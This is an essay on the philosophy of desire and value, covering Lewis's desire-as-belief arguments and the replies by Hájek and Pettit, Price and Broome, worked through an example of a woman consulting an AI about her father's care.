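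The same holds for Jeffrey conditioning. *The kinematics of belief and desire* assumes that a change in the probabilities of some alternatives does not affect their desirability relative to one another. In its example, a lecturer who would much rather teach advanced decision theory than introductory logic hears a rumour about which course the head of department intends to assign. The rumour does not change how strongly the lecturer prefers the first course to the second.

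The AI's ranking of w₁ above w₂ is an ordinary fact, so Ana can condition on it as evidence. Doing so removes the worlds in which the AI ranks them otherwise, but it doesn't reorder the ones that remain.

An agent could satisfy the expert principle over purely factual worlds if she already ranked those worlds by the verdicts the AI gives in them. But then she would want the AI's approval itself, rather than treat it as evidence of what is good. She would have as much reason to talk the AI into approving as to do what it approved of.

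Conversation might change Ana's ranking without any conditioning. *The kinematics of belief and desire* notes that how someone learns something can affect them apart from what they learn, as when someone learns that there is a snake in the house by standing on it. Similarly, a sympathetic AI's tone might change what Ana cares about.

To learn a value by conditioning, Ana needs possibilities that agree on the facts but differ in value. Let h₁ be the hypothesis that an old person's contentment matters most, and h₂ the hypothesis that length of life matters most. Ana starts with a credence of 0.4 in h₁ and 0.6 in h₂, and she regards both hypotheses as independent of which factual world is actual. She thinks the AI would favour w₁ with probability 0.9 if h₁ is true and 0.4 if h₂ is true. When it favours w₁, her credence in h₁ rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6.

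| | Value if h₁ | Value if h₂ | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁: he stays, three contented years | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| w₂: he moves, five duller years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The values in the first two columns have not changed, as the proof requires. But w₁ now ranks above w₂, and the two possibilities differ only in their facts, so conditioning alone has changed Ana's basic values.

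One may ask why the columns should contain those numbers. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a "Principal Moral Principle" that would supply them:

V(A given that A is good to degree i) = i.

If Ana accepts this principle, she treats goodness itself as the expert. Each column then records only how good the two worlds are according to one hypothesis, with nothing added for her own tastes. The table is consistent with Jeffrey's theory and doesn't require the equation that Lewis attacked.

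### The four requirements

For Ana to learn a value in this way, the AI's statement has to meet four requirements: shared content, evidence, uptake and stability.

*Shared content* means that the AI asserts the same proposition that Ana's desire depends on. Suppose the AI uses "better" to mean "more often approved of, afterwards, by families in surveys". Its statement may be true and Ana may believe it, but she wants to know whether staying would be good for her father, and she may think the families were consoling themselves. The mismatch could also be harder to notice. Hájek and Pettit explore the idea that "good" is indexical, so that what it picks out depends partly on an agent's state of mind. If so, Ana and the AI could both call staying good and assert different things, as two people do when each says "I am hungry".

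The utterance must also be *evidence*, meaning that it can change her credence in that proposition. Suppose an AI endorses whatever the user seems to favour. Ana's credence that staying would be good is 0.66, and she thinks this AI would call it good with probability 0.8 whether or not it is. Conditioning on the AI calling it good gives 0.66 × 0.8 / (0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.8) = 0.66, so her credence doesn't change. How closely actual systems resemble this one is an empirical question. If her credence began at 0, even an ideally reliable AI could not change it, because conditioning never raises a credence from 0.

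*Uptake* requires that when her credence changes, her desire changes accordingly. It can fail through ordinary irrationality, since people often want things that they know won't satisfy them, as Bradley and Stefánsson remark. It can also fail in someone whose attitudes are coherent. Suppose Ana rates w₁ at 0.50 and w₂ at 0.52 whichever hypothesis is true. She has opinions about what is good but doesn't care about it. Even if the AI completely convinces her of h₁, her averages will remain 0.50 and 0.52. To call this a mistake, an anti-Humean needs a norm such as the desire-as-belief thesis or the Principal Moral Principle.

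*Stability* means that the link between desire and evaluative belief survives this update and later ones. In the earlier example, approval from the AI that judged only the plan's merits raised both C(A°) and C(A° given A) from 1/2 to 2/3. Ana might then consult the other AI, which approves of good plans and also of whatever the user is going to do anyway. If it approves, she can rule out the case in which he moves and staying would not have been good, which had a credence of 1/6 after the first update. C(A°) then rises to (2/3) / (5/6) = 4/5, while C(A° given A) stays at 2/3, so Independence fails. Ana could not have predicted this failure from the first conversation, which preserved Independence.

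Principles about fact can be unstable too, which leaves open how much stability to demand. Under Lewis's own Principal Principle, one's credence in a proposition, given that its objective chance is x, should be x. *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (2013) shows that Jeffrey conditioning does not preserve this principle either, and argues that Lewis's reason for rejecting desire-as-belief also counts against the Principal Principle. One could give up both, but Arntzenius calls the Principal Principle "eminently plausible". If it is worth keeping even though some shifts in credence break it, then requiring a principle to survive every conceivable update is too strict.

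## Hájek and Pettit: letting the meaning of "good" depend on the agent

Lewis's proofs hold A° fixed while Ana's credences change. Hájek and Pettit keep the equation V(A) = C(A°) and give up the fixed A°. With its quantifiers written out, the thesis that Lewis refuted is:

For every A there is a proposition A° such that, for every pair of credence and desirability functions (C, V), V(A) = C(A°).

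Reversing the order gives what they call Indexical Desire-as-Belief:

For every pair (C, V) and every A, there is a proposition A° such that V(A) = C(A°).

The first claim requires each A to have the same value proposition for all agents at all times. The second lets two people have different value propositions for the same A, and lets Ana's change when she learns something. Only the change within one person blocks Lewis's proof, because the proof follows a single agent through an update.

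The four-cell example shows how. After Ana learned "A or A°", three combinations had a credence of 1/3 each, and her credence in A° was 2/3, while Invariance kept V(A) at 1/2. Now suppose that her new state comes with a new A°. (This construction is an illustration.) Where her father stays, the new A° is true in the same cases as the old one. Where he moves, it is true only if a fair coin, tossed last night in another city, landed heads. Then

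C(new A°) = 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and C(new A° given A) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

Both equal V(A), so the equation and Independence hold again. Hájek and Pettit illustrate this with a diagram in which the boundary of A° moves out of the way as probability flows towards it. They claim only that A° *might* move in the right way, which is enough to stop Lewis from deriving a contradiction.

### Lewis's reply that this is too easy

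The coin has nothing to do with Ana's father, and Lewis anticipated this sort of trick. If the defender may pick a new A° for every state of mind, she need only find some proposition whose credence happens to equal V(A). Lewis thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory", because nothing about such a proposition makes it the proposition that A is objectively good.

Hájek and Pettit answer with Lewis's earlier remark that "a trivial truth is still a truth". They also point out that in 1988 he set out to refute only opponents who claimed a necessary connection between beliefs and desires and had not promised an objective ethics. But they doubt that the victory is quite so easy, because a human being's credences plausibly take only finitely many values, so some degrees of desire may fall between them. If Ana made no distinctions finer than the four equal cells, for instance,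 her credences could only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and a desirability of 0.66 would match none of them. Hájek and Pettit therefore suggest restricting the thesis to agents whose credences take every value from 0 to 1.

This seems right as an account of what Lewis proved, but it doesn't yet help Ana. On the evening before the forecast, she valued her father's staying at 0.66, and she could also have had a credence of 0.66 that a ball drawn from a certain urn would be red. The proposition that the ball is red would then satisfy the equation, but a tip that it was red should not make her want her father to stay. To help her, A° has to change with her state of mind while remaining a proposition about value. Hájek and Pettit think that several existing theories of "good" and "right" describe such propositions.

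### "Good" as a report of approval

On a theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls a prospect good expresses the belief that she approves of it. When Ana says that it is good for her father to stay, the content of her sentence is "I approve of his staying". James Dreier's speaker-relativism (1990) is a related view, on which the content is that the prospect accords with the relevant standards, and the context of utterance determines which standards are relevant. Hájek and Pettit assume for simplicity that these standards are the speaker's own. In terms they borrow from David Kaplan, "good" has the same *character* for everyone, as "I" does, but its *content* varies from speaker to speaker.

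Expressivists hold that calling something good expresses approval and does not report it, but Frank Jackson and Pettit have argued that the difference is small. If people express approval by a voluntary convention, they will call a thing good when they believe that they approve of it and think it is a suitable time to let others know. Hájek and Pettit consider this very close to reporting approval. An expressivist could reply that a remark need not report the speaker's attitude just because she believes she has it. Someone who sincerely says that it is raining usually believes that she believes it, but her remark is about the weather.

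All these theories make A° depend on the speaker's attitudes, which can change as she learns, but none of them yields the equation by itself. If Ana knows her own mind, she is certain either that she approves of her father's staying or that she doesn't, so her credence in A° is 1 or 0. Yet her desire may have a strength of 0.66. For the equation to hold, her credence that she approves would have to equal the strength of her desire. Being sure that one approves is also different from approving strongly. As Bradley and Stefánsson observe, one can be almost certain that saving either of two drowning friends would be good and still want much more to save both.

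Hájek and Pettit add a further assumption instead of trying to derive the equation. The assumption, which philosophers call internalism, is that believing something good brings a corresponding desire with it, at least in a rational person. They claim that Lewis's proofs pose no problem for someone who accepts both internalism and an indexical account of "good", but they don't argue for either view.

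### Disagreement and like minds

Lewis had met an indexical defence before, in the debate about conditionals. If the content of "if A then B" varied with the speaker's credences, he asked, "how are disagreements about a conditional possible, or changes of mind?" The same difficulty arises for "good". Suppose Ana says that it would be good for their father to stay, and her brother says that it would be bad. On the indexical view, she reports her approval and he reports his disapproval. Both reports can be true, so the siblings have not contradicted each other.

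Hájek and Pettit reply that people can disagree in a looser sense. Suppose speakers take themselves to be "isomorphically minded", meaning that they would all approve of the same things if they formed their attitudes from the right inputs and by the right processes. A difference in approval is then a sign that at least one of them has used the wrong inputs or processes. So Ana and her brother have a reason to keep talking, even though neither has denied what the other said.

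The reply explains why the conversation is worth having, but it gives Ana and her brother no common proposition to be right or wrong about. Each is looking for the source of a mismatch. The answer to Lewis's question about changes of mind is similar. If Ana called the plan bad in March and calls it good in April, she has not retracted anything, though she can still ask which attitude she formed properly.

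On the subjectivist reading, when the AI tells Ana that her father's staying would be good, it is reporting its own approval. Her desire depends on whether *she* approves, so the requirement of shared content fails. The AI's approval could still be evidence about her. If their minds are similar and the AI approves of something that she doesn't, she may have formed her attitude badly.

The strength of this evidence depends on how sure Ana is that her mind and the AI's are alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a credence of 1/2 that she would approve of his staying if she had formed her attitude properly. If their minds are alike, the AI's verdict will match hers with probability 0.9. If they are not, it is equally likely to approve or disapprove. If Ana is 80% sure that their minds are alike, her probability that the AI will approve is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if she would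 approve and 0.18 if she wouldn't, so its approval raises her credence to 0.82. If she is only 20% sure, those probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, and its approval raises her credence only to 0.58.

Among people, a common biology and partly similar upbringings give the assumption some support. The case for an AI is weaker. Developers train these systems on human writing and on people's ratings of their answers, so the systems' verdicts often resemble human ones. But two minds can agree on many familiar cases and disagree on a new one, and Hájek and Pettit need the agreement to come from how the minds work. If Ana and the AI differ in their basic make-up, they could respond differently to the same inputs without either being mistaken, and their disagreement would give her no reason to reconsider. It is also unclear whether an AI approves of anything. If it doesn't, its sentence is false on the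 subjectivist reading, even if the advice is excellent.

Ana would not need a system with a mind like hers. A system with no attitudes at all might still predict hers, much as a bookseller's records can be used to predict which novels a customer will finish. She could then treat its answer as evidence about an ordinary fact, in this case one about her own psychology.

### Learning a proposition that her desire no longer depends on

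Suppose the AI's answer convinces Ana of A°. Under the original thesis, her desire would have to match her credence in A°. Under the indexical thesis, her new desire has to match her credence in the *new* A°, which her certainty of the old A° doesn't determine.

In the four-cell example, conditioning on the old A° leaves two combinations with a credence of 1/2 each, and C(old A°) = 1. The original thesis would now require V(A) = 1. But suppose Ana values her father's staying at 1/2 whether or not the old A° is true. Then V(A) stays at 1/2, and the indexical thesis permits this as long as some proposition with a credence of 1/2 can serve as the new A°. Learning a value from the AI would require her desire to adjust to the value proposition, but here the proposition has changed instead. So the indexical thesis doesn't let Ana learn the value unless a more specific theory connects the old A°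 to the new one.

Russell and Hawthorne discuss a general version of this reply to Lewis, in which each claim about value is relative to a state of mind. They agree that it blocks the triviality results, and they extend it to "better", the word the AI used. Once someone is certain of two propositions, neither is news to her, so she values them equally and should reject the claim that one is better *relative to her present state*. This removes the contradiction that the unrelativized principle produced. But they report an objection from two referees, who asked why someone who learns how much she used to value something should have to go on valuing it that much. They say that an argument could perhaps be found, but that the relativized principle lacks the immediate appeal of the original.

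Their own counterexample concerns someone who is unsure of her state of mind. She is looking at either a real Rembrandt, which she would value at 15, or an excellent forgery, which she would value at 5. If the painting is real, her evidence rules out a forgery. If it is a forgery, her evidence leaves both possibilities open. In fact it is a forgery, so she gives each possibility equal weight and values the painting at 10, but she isn't certain that she is in this state. Then someone tells her, truly, that she values it at 10. Since she would do so only if the painting were a forgery, she works out that it is fake, and her valuation drops to 5. An AI that had inferred Ana's attitudes from her messages could affect her in the same way, because an accurate report of what she wanted could give her a reason to stop wanting it.

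The equation can hold after every update, because A° changes whenever it has to. But Ana needs her desire to stay connected to the particular proposition that the AI asserted, and the indexical thesis doesn't guarantee that this connection will last through even one conversation.

### What Ana would want if she were idealized

An obvious repair is to define "good" by reference to an improved version of the speaker. When Ana says "A is good", she would mean that she would want A if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. What she would want under those conditions does not depend on how confident she is of anything today, so A° has the same content before and after she learns something. The AI can assert the same proposition by telling her, "You would want him to stay if you knew everything and had thought it through." An internalist can also plausibly require Ana's desires to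 follow her beliefs about this proposition.

Fixing the content, however, restores the premise of Lewis's argument that the indexical thesis removed. Since Ana is asking the AI, she must be unsure what her idealized self would want. If the AI endorses whatever her idealized self would want and also whatever she is going to do anyway, she again learns only "A or A°" from its endorsement, and the equation fails as before if Invariance holds. This is why Bradley and Stefánsson count Lewis's argument as a problem for subjectivists too.

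A defender could try to let the content vary slightly by saying that "good" means what Ana would want if she reasoned well from the attitudes she has *now*. But then each update changes the attitudes that "now" picks out, so the AI's lesson is about what she would want given attitudes she no longer has. If the defender specifies a time, say noon on Monday, the content is fixed again and the proof applies.

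So the indexical reply faces a dilemma. If the content of A° is fixed, Ana can learn it from the AI, but Lewis's proof applies unless she gives up one of his other premises, and then the indexical reading isn't what blocks the proof. If the content changes, the proof fails, but the step from what she has learned to what she now desires may fail too. This second problem arises only when she cannot tell how the content will change. Bradley and Stefánsson also allow value propositions to shift, but only when the zero point of the desirability scale changes, and Ana could correct for that. Subjectivism about "good" includes no comparable rule for getting from the old proposition to the new one.

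### "Right" relative to Ana's own credences

Hájek and Pettit think that their strategy is more plausible for "right" than for "good". On a common version of consequentialism, the right option is the one with the highest expected goodness. A consequentialist can make rightness relative to the agent by using either her view of what is good or her probabilities. The first is hard to accept, because most people think that someone can be mistaken about what is good and so about what is right. The second has respectable support, because if only actual results counted, a reckless act that happened to turn out well would be right.

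Hájek and Pettit argue that non-consequentialists need the agent's probabilities too. Someone who thinks people should keep their own promises, even when breaking one would lead others to keep more, still has to act on her memory of what she promised and her estimate of what will fulfil it. So whichever theory Ana holds, "right" can mean "right given the credences of the person choosing".

For advice, this view has an advantage over subjectivism about "good". The content of "moving him is right for Ana" depends on Ana's credences no matter who says it, so she and the AI assert the same proposition even if their minds differ.

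The AI could also know more about that proposition than she does, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the first table, with a credence of 0.6 in a mild winter, staying had an expected value of 0.66 and moving 0.56. Suppose Ana also thinks that her father has a probability of 0.5 of a bad fall at home and 0.1 in the care home, whatever the weather, and that a fall would take 0.3 off the value of any outcome. She has not done the sum and assumes that staying is still ahead. The AI does it for her and finds that staying comes to 0.66 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.51 and moving to 0.56 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.53. By her own credences and values, moving is right. When she sees this, she changes her preference, but her basic values stay the same.

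This is useful advice, but conditioning is a poor model of it. An ideal Bayesian agent gives every truth of arithmetic a credence of 1, so if she knows her own credences and values, she already knows which option ranks highest. The AI can inform Ana only because she falls short of the ideal that Lewis's argument assumes. Hájek and Pettit add the proviso "assuming that agents can have such credences" when they discuss beliefs about which option is rational in the Bayesian sense.

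Credence-relative content also changes when the AI contributes new facts. In the simpler case without falls, suppose the AI has seen the forecast of a hard winter and Ana has not. Staying is right by her credences, so if the AI says "moving is right for you", its statement is false. But she may guess that it has seen the forecast. If she becomes certain of this and updates, staying drops to 0.48 and moving to 0.53, and the statement becomes true because she took it seriously. According to Hájek and Pettit, such exchanges are still worthwhile because when two people differ about what is right only because their credences differ, at least one of them may lack information that both consider relevant. The AI would do better to tell Ana about the forecast.

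None of this helps if the AI disputes the values themselves. If it ranks three contented years at home above five duller years in care, and Ana disagrees despite accepting all the same facts, their dispute is about goodness. Hájek and Pettit describe consequentialists who use "good" in a neutral sense that doesn't vary with the agent, and they say the indexical defence is unavailable for that sense. They also allow that their reply may not affect the spirit of Hume's doctrine. They suggest that Hume surely meant that desires are distinct from beliefs about a world independent of those desires. Ana's question about what would be good for her father seems to be about such a world.

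### The parallel defence of conditionals

The idea came from the debate over the probabilities of conditionals. In 1976 Bas van Fraassen answered Lewis's proof in that debate by letting the content of a conditional vary with the speaker's credences. Hájek and Pettit name that exchange as an important source of their proposal, which applies the same defence to desire.

A later version, in Bacon's *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (2014), makes the content of a conditional depend on the evidence salient in the conversation instead of on someone's entire credence function, which could matter for testimony. The probability of the conditional has to match the conditional probability only for a person whose total evidence is that salient evidence. In one of his examples, Alice will hear about a coin if someone flipped it and it landed tails, and otherwise she will hear nothing. When she says "if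 the coin was flipped, it landed heads", her sentence is true exactly when she has heard nothing. Bob knows the arrangement but not what Alice has heard. If he thinks there was a 10% chance of a flip (a figure added here), he should be 95% confident that her sentence would be true, although his credence in heads given a flip is only 1/2. Bacon thinks that people rarely notice such differences between the two credences because hearing someone assert a conditional usually makes the hearer's evidence match the speaker's.

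The literature seems to lack a worked-out counterpart for desire, but one can sketch it. Suppose A° depends on a body of evidence E, and the thesis requires V(A) = C(A°) only of someone whose total evidence is E. If Ana and the AI first told each other everything they knew, their evidence would match, and they could mean the same thing by "good" without having the same attitudes. That would improve on subjectivism. But when the AI then tells her that staying is good, her evidence grows beyond E. The thesis now connects her desire with the A° for this larger body of evidence, so the problem of uptake returns.

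Another response is to deny that a reasonable person who conditions on evidence always remains reasonable. Van Fraassen (2024) discusses this question for conditionals in *Probabilities of Conditionals*. If conditioning can make a person unreasonable, the equation for desire could hold for all reasonable people and still fail for someone who has conditioned on certain evidence. Ana could then become unreasonable by responding correctly to what the AI told her.

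Russell and Hawthorne think that keeping principles of this kind without relativizing them requires letting the order of learning matter, which it never does in conditioning. They sketch a model in which "A is better than B" tests the hearer's state. If she already values A above B, she passes and her state doesn't change. Otherwise she has to reject the claim. Ana passes the test for "staying is better" before the forecast, when she values staying at 0.66 and the alternative at 0.56, but fails it afterwards, when the values are 0.48 and 0.53. The model avoids Lewis's result, though Russell and Hawthorne do not present it as realistic. It also means that the AI can't teach Ana anything by calling an option better, because she can accept the claim only if she already has the preference.

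## Price's conditional belief and Broome's expected goodness

Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's equation and let the value proposition change. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, did the reverse. He left A° alone and changed the equation, so that a rational agent desires A as strongly as she believes that A is good on the supposition that A is true:

V(A) = C(A° given A).

His example, which Piller quotes at length in *Doing What Is Best*, concerns an inheritance. The narrator's Aunt Agatha may die in a certain year. He is her sole heir and cares only about money, so in his view her death would be good if and only if she leaves a fortune. She will leave one unless there is a recession, which he thinks is as likely as not. But Agatha would hate to die in a bear market, so in a recession she would try to stay alive.

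Suppose her probability of dying that year is 1/4 in a recession and 3/4 otherwise (figures added here). The narrator's credence that her death would be good is his credence that there will be no recession, 1/2. But her death would be evidence that there was no recession, so his credence in no recession given that she dies is higher, at (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4. If a death with a fortune has value 1 and a death without one has value 0, the averaging rule gives V(A) = 3/4. Price's equation also gives 3/4, while the original thesis gives 1/2.

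Price advises assessing an outcome "under the hypothesis that it is the actual outcome" whenever that makes a difference, which it often does. In Piller's example, John comes to a party only when he is in a good mood, and his good mood makes the party go well. His arrival is therefore evidence that his arrival is a good thing. But Lewis's thesis and Invariance together imply that nothing can be evidence of its own goodness.

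### Doing without Independence

In a passage from his second paper that Hájek and Pettit quote, Lewis restates desire-as-belief as a pair of claims, Price's equation and Independence. Price had kept only the first, which Collins, making the same division, calls "Desire-as-Conditional-Belief". Lewis's 1996 refutation attacks only Independence, so someone who accepts Price's equation alone can agree with every step of it.

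Independence doesn't return when Ana learns something. If she learns that her father is staying, Price's equation sets her new desirability for his staying at C_A(A° given A). This equals the old value, C(A° given A), so Invariance holds, and C(A°) isn't used in the calculation.

The two imagined AIs from the discussion of Lewis's proof show the benefit of Price's equation. One approved of good plans and also of anything the user was going to do anyway. Its approval raised C(A°) but left C(A° given A) at 1/2, so on Price's equation Ana's desire also stays at 1/2. That seems right, because the AI would have approved of his staying in any case. The other AI judged only the plan's merits, and its approval raised both credences to 2/3, so her desire rises to 2/3. If she consults them one after the other, her desire ends at 2/3 and the equation still holds. Price's equation therefore meets the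 stability requirement in the case where Lewis's thesis failed it.

A drawback of this is that A° matters only where A is true. Ana could become much more confident that staying would be good without wanting it any more, if all her new confidence concerned cases in which he moves.

Piller objects that Price's equation gives some people inconsistent attitudes. Suppose some people believe that the actual world contains every good thing and nothing else, and have a credence of, say, 1/2 that A will happen. Piller thinks they should also value A at 1/2. But they are certain that A is good if it happens, and that its negation is good if that happens, so the equation gives both a desirability of 1. Piller concludes that they believe A and its negation are both good, in a world that can contain only one of them.

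This objection doesn't seem to work. The two certainties are conditional on different possibilities. These optimists think that whatever happens will turn out to be for the best, so neither outcome would be better news than the other. The averaging rule gives the same result, since every world they consider possible has the top value.

### One proposition that every rational agent wants

Price's equation and Jeffrey's averaging rule together make every desire depend on a single value proposition, although Price's equation alone appears to give each proposition its own.

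Take a world w that settles every question, including whether it would be good for w to be actual. On the supposition that w is actual, the proposition w° is either certainly true or certainly false. C(w° given w) is therefore 1 or 0, and so is V(w). Let G be the set of all worlds with value 1. By averaging,

V(A) = sum over w of V(w) × C(w given A) = C(G given A).

Since the halo propositions are the same for every agent, G is too. Lewis called the resulting thesis Desire by Necessity: there is one proposition G such that every rational agent desires each A to the degree that she expects G to be true if A is. (Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that an anti-Humean has to believe in worlds that evaluate themselves, as this derivation assumes.)

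The result also limits what A° can mean. Suppose A is true at w, and Ana becomes certain that w is actual. Then V(A) equals V(w) by averaging, and it equals her credence in A° by Price's equation. So wherever A is true, A° is true exactly when the whole world is good. An example Piller uses against the original thesis also shows how odd this is. It may be good that you are happy and two plus two equals four, but only because it is good that you are happy. The arithmetic is neither good nor bad. Under Price's equation, "it is good that two plus two equals four" would be true in every good world and false in every other.

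Price's A° therefore has to mean something like "A is true and things are good", at least in the worlds where A is true, rather than that A contributes something good. That may be enough for Ana, who has to choose between two living arrangements for her father. She can compare how likely things are to be good if he is at home with how likely they are to be good if he is in care.

Price's conditional version of Lewis's equation avoids a commitment that Schwarz finds odd in the original. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz imagines an agent, Frederic, whose only basic desire is that the world be as it ought to be. Frederic satisfies Lewis's original equation, with "A ought to be the case" in place of "A is good". He leaves several good worlds open, so there is some A that is true only in good worlds but not in all of them. The equation makes him certain that A ought to be the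 case, but it also gives him some credence that A ought *not* to be the case, because some good worlds lie outside A. He must therefore give some credence to A and its negation both being obligatory, and Schwarz finds it odd that his basic desire should commit him to this. On Price's version (a consequence worked out here), Frederic can hold that A ought to be the case in the good worlds where A is true, and that its negation ought to be the case in the good worlds where the negation is true, so no world contains both obligations.

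### Lewis's complaint

Lewis allowed that Desire by Necessity was anti-Humean but called it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", and he said almost nothing to support this. His reason may have been that the anti-Humean wanted some beliefs to bring desires with them. Under Desire by Necessity, every rational agent starts with a desire for G, whatever she believes, and wants other things because she thinks they make G likely. This differs from a Humean explanation only in that the starting desire is compulsory. A Humean would explain why someone wants an umbrella by her desire to stay dry and her belief that an umbrella will keep her dry.

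This description of the thesis is fair, but the thesis leaves the Humean with less than she might want. In the strong doctrine that Hájek and Pettit trace to Hume, no belief rationally requires a particular desire. Desire by Necessity contradicts this. It implies that anyone who is certain that things will be good if A is true has to desire A to the highest degree, and that two rational people with the same credences about fact and value have to want the same things to the same degree. But each desire matches a conditional credence rather than a credence in one proposition, so they can't find a belief that matches it.

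Broome, who had proposed a more general version of the thesis in 1991, thought anti-Humeans should never have asked for a single belief to match each desire. In a line that Piller quotes, he wrote that "an expectation is not a belief". The anti-Humean he describes holds that people sometimes do what will serve the good according to their beliefs, and that the only desires involved result from beliefs alone. It is debatable whether the desire for G results from belief alone, because it doesn't result from any particular belief, but it also isn't a taste that some rational people have and others lack.

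The complaint matters little to Ana's question, which is whether evidence about what is good can change what she wants. Such evidence can, even if it does so through a standing desire for the good.

### Degrees of goodness

A more practical defect is that G has only two levels, good and not good, so it can't distinguish uncertainty about how good something is from certainty that it is mediocre. Piller points out the difference between being convinced that your phone works only half the time and thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly. Similarly, Ana might be sure that her father will have a tolerable life in the care home, or she might think his life there is equally likely to be wonderful or wretched.

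Broome's desire-as-expectation thesis replaces G with a set of propositions, one for each level of goodness. Let G_i be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then

V(A) = sum over i of i × C(G_i given A).

The desirability of A is how good Ana expects the world to be if A is true. The levels of goodness can be any numbers, not only those from 0 to 1. If the only levels are 1 and 0, the formula reduces to C(G given A), which is Desire by Necessity.

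Bradley and Stefánsson derive the formula from Jeffrey's averaging rule. They divide A by how good the world is, where G_i says that the world is good to degree i. By Jeffrey's rule, V(A) is the sum of V(A and G_i) × C(G_i given A). Every world in G_i has value i, so the average V(A and G_i) is also i, and V(A) is the sum of i × C(G_i given A).

The controversy is all about the assumption that every world in G_i has value i. A Humean can make it true by definition. She sorts worlds by how much Ana wants them and calls the result a ranking by goodness, in which case Broome's formula adds nothing to Jeffrey's. An anti-Humean sorts worlds by how good they really are and claims that a rational person values each one accordingly. Broome thinks both sides should accept the equation and argue about what makes a world good. Piller agrees that this is where they differ, but asks how an anti-Humean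 can state her view without something like desire-as-belief. I think she can, by adding to Broome's formula the claim that Ana's desires don't determine which worlds belong to G_i. Ana needs that claim because if her desires determined the levels, an AI's statement about the levels would only be about what she wants.

Collins's doubt about adding levels, mentioned earlier, concerns a different formula. He equates V(A) with the expected goodness *of A*, using the agent's present credences, and Lewis's argument applies to this formula as it did to the original. Broome's formula instead uses the goodness of the world and credences given A, and these two changes protect it from Lewis's argument.

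### The example with two hypotheses

Suppose Ana knows how her father would live in each place and is unsure only about what matters. Hypothesis 1 is that contentment matters most, and it puts the value of his staying at home at 10 and of his moving to the care home at 4. Hypothesis 2 is that safety and length of life matter most, and it puts them at 2 and 6. She has a credence of 0.3 in hypothesis 1 and 0.7 in hypothesis 2, and sees no connection between which is true and where he will live. (The numbers, and the calculations that follow, are an illustration.)

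Given that he stays, her credence that the world is good to degree 10 is 0.3, and her credence that it is good to degree 2 is 0.7. Broome's formula makes the value of staying 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The value of moving is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4, so she prefers the care home.

She asks an AI which hypothesis is true. She thinks it will pick the right one 80% of the time, whichever that is and wherever her father ends up living. It picks hypothesis 1. Her new credence in that hypothesis is

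0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Expected goodness before | Expected goodness after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's credence before | 0.3 | 0.7 | | |
| Ana's credence after | 0.63 | 0.37 | | |
| Father stays at home | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Father moves to a care home | 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

She now prefers that he stay, although she has learned nothing about his health, the weather or the stairs. Broome's equation held both before and after her preference changed.

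Keeping her father at home has the higher expected value once her credence in hypothesis 1 passes 0.4. Given her initial credence, an AI that was right about 61% of the time could have raised it that far. She could also have worked out in advance that the question was worth asking. The AI had a 0.38 probability of picking hypothesis 1, in which case she would keep her father at home, with an expected value of about 7.1. It had a 0.62 probability of picking hypothesis 2, in which case she would choose the care home, with an expected value of about 5.8. The expected value of asking was therefore about 6.3, compared with 5.4 without asking.

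### What the AI's answer leaves alone

The answer doesn't change the four numbers in the middle of the table. Conditioning moves credence from one hypothesis to the other, but it can't change the value of staying under hypothesis 1 from 10 to 7. Suppose the AI replies that even if contentment matters most, company matters so much to contentment that the care home deserves a 9. If that is a claim about how lonely people feel, it is factual evidence. If it is a claim about value, it amounts to another hypothesis, and Ana can take it seriously only if she already gave it some credence.

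She also needs a common scale. Staying is better by 6 under hypothesis 1, and moving is better by 4 under hypothesis 2. She can weigh these numbers against each other only if a unit of goodness is the same size under both. Suppose that Ana had divided both of hypothesis 1's values by three. Its ranking of the two options would be unchanged, but staying would be better by only 2. After the AI's answer, the weighted advantage of staying would be 0.63 × 2, or about 1.3, and that of moving would be 0.37 × 4, or about 1.5. She would still choose the care home. The same advice therefore leads to opposite decisions depending on the scale, and the advice doesn't determine which scale is right.

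Testimony from the AI can teach Ana which of several ways of valuing things is correct, but she must already have a way of comparing them. If she wanted the AI to settle the scale as well, she could split hypothesis 1 into a version in which contentment matters enormously and a version in which it matters only somewhat more than safety, and ask which is right. Her table would then need numbers for each version on one scale, and she would have to supply those before the answer could influence her.

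### What Ana should condition on

In general, no proposition has a credence that always equals C(G given A), for the reason Lewis gave about conditionals. If "staying would be good" stood for such a proposition, the AI could assert it, Ana could condition on it, and her desire would follow.

Aunt Agatha's case shows the size of the gap. Let G be true if things turn out well for the narrator. C(G given A) is 3/4, but it would fall to 0 if he learned there was a recession and rise to 1 if he learned there was none. If his credence in a fixed proposition S always matched C(G given A), his present credence in S would have to be the average of 0 and 1 weighted by how likely he thinks a recession is, which is 1/2 rather than 3/4.

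The credence in S and the desirability of A average the same conditional values, but the credence weights them by C(E), where E is what the agent might learn, and the desirability weights them by C(E given A). The two can differ whenever A is a sign of what the evidence will be. Assuming that the agent can learn only a few things doesn't avoid the problem. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, Lewis obtained his result about conditionals for someone whose possible evidence consists of a single list of mutually exclusive propositions. Bradley and Stefánsson report that Broome, for the same reason, warns against identifying the credence that A is good to degree i with the credence that the world is good to degree i given A.

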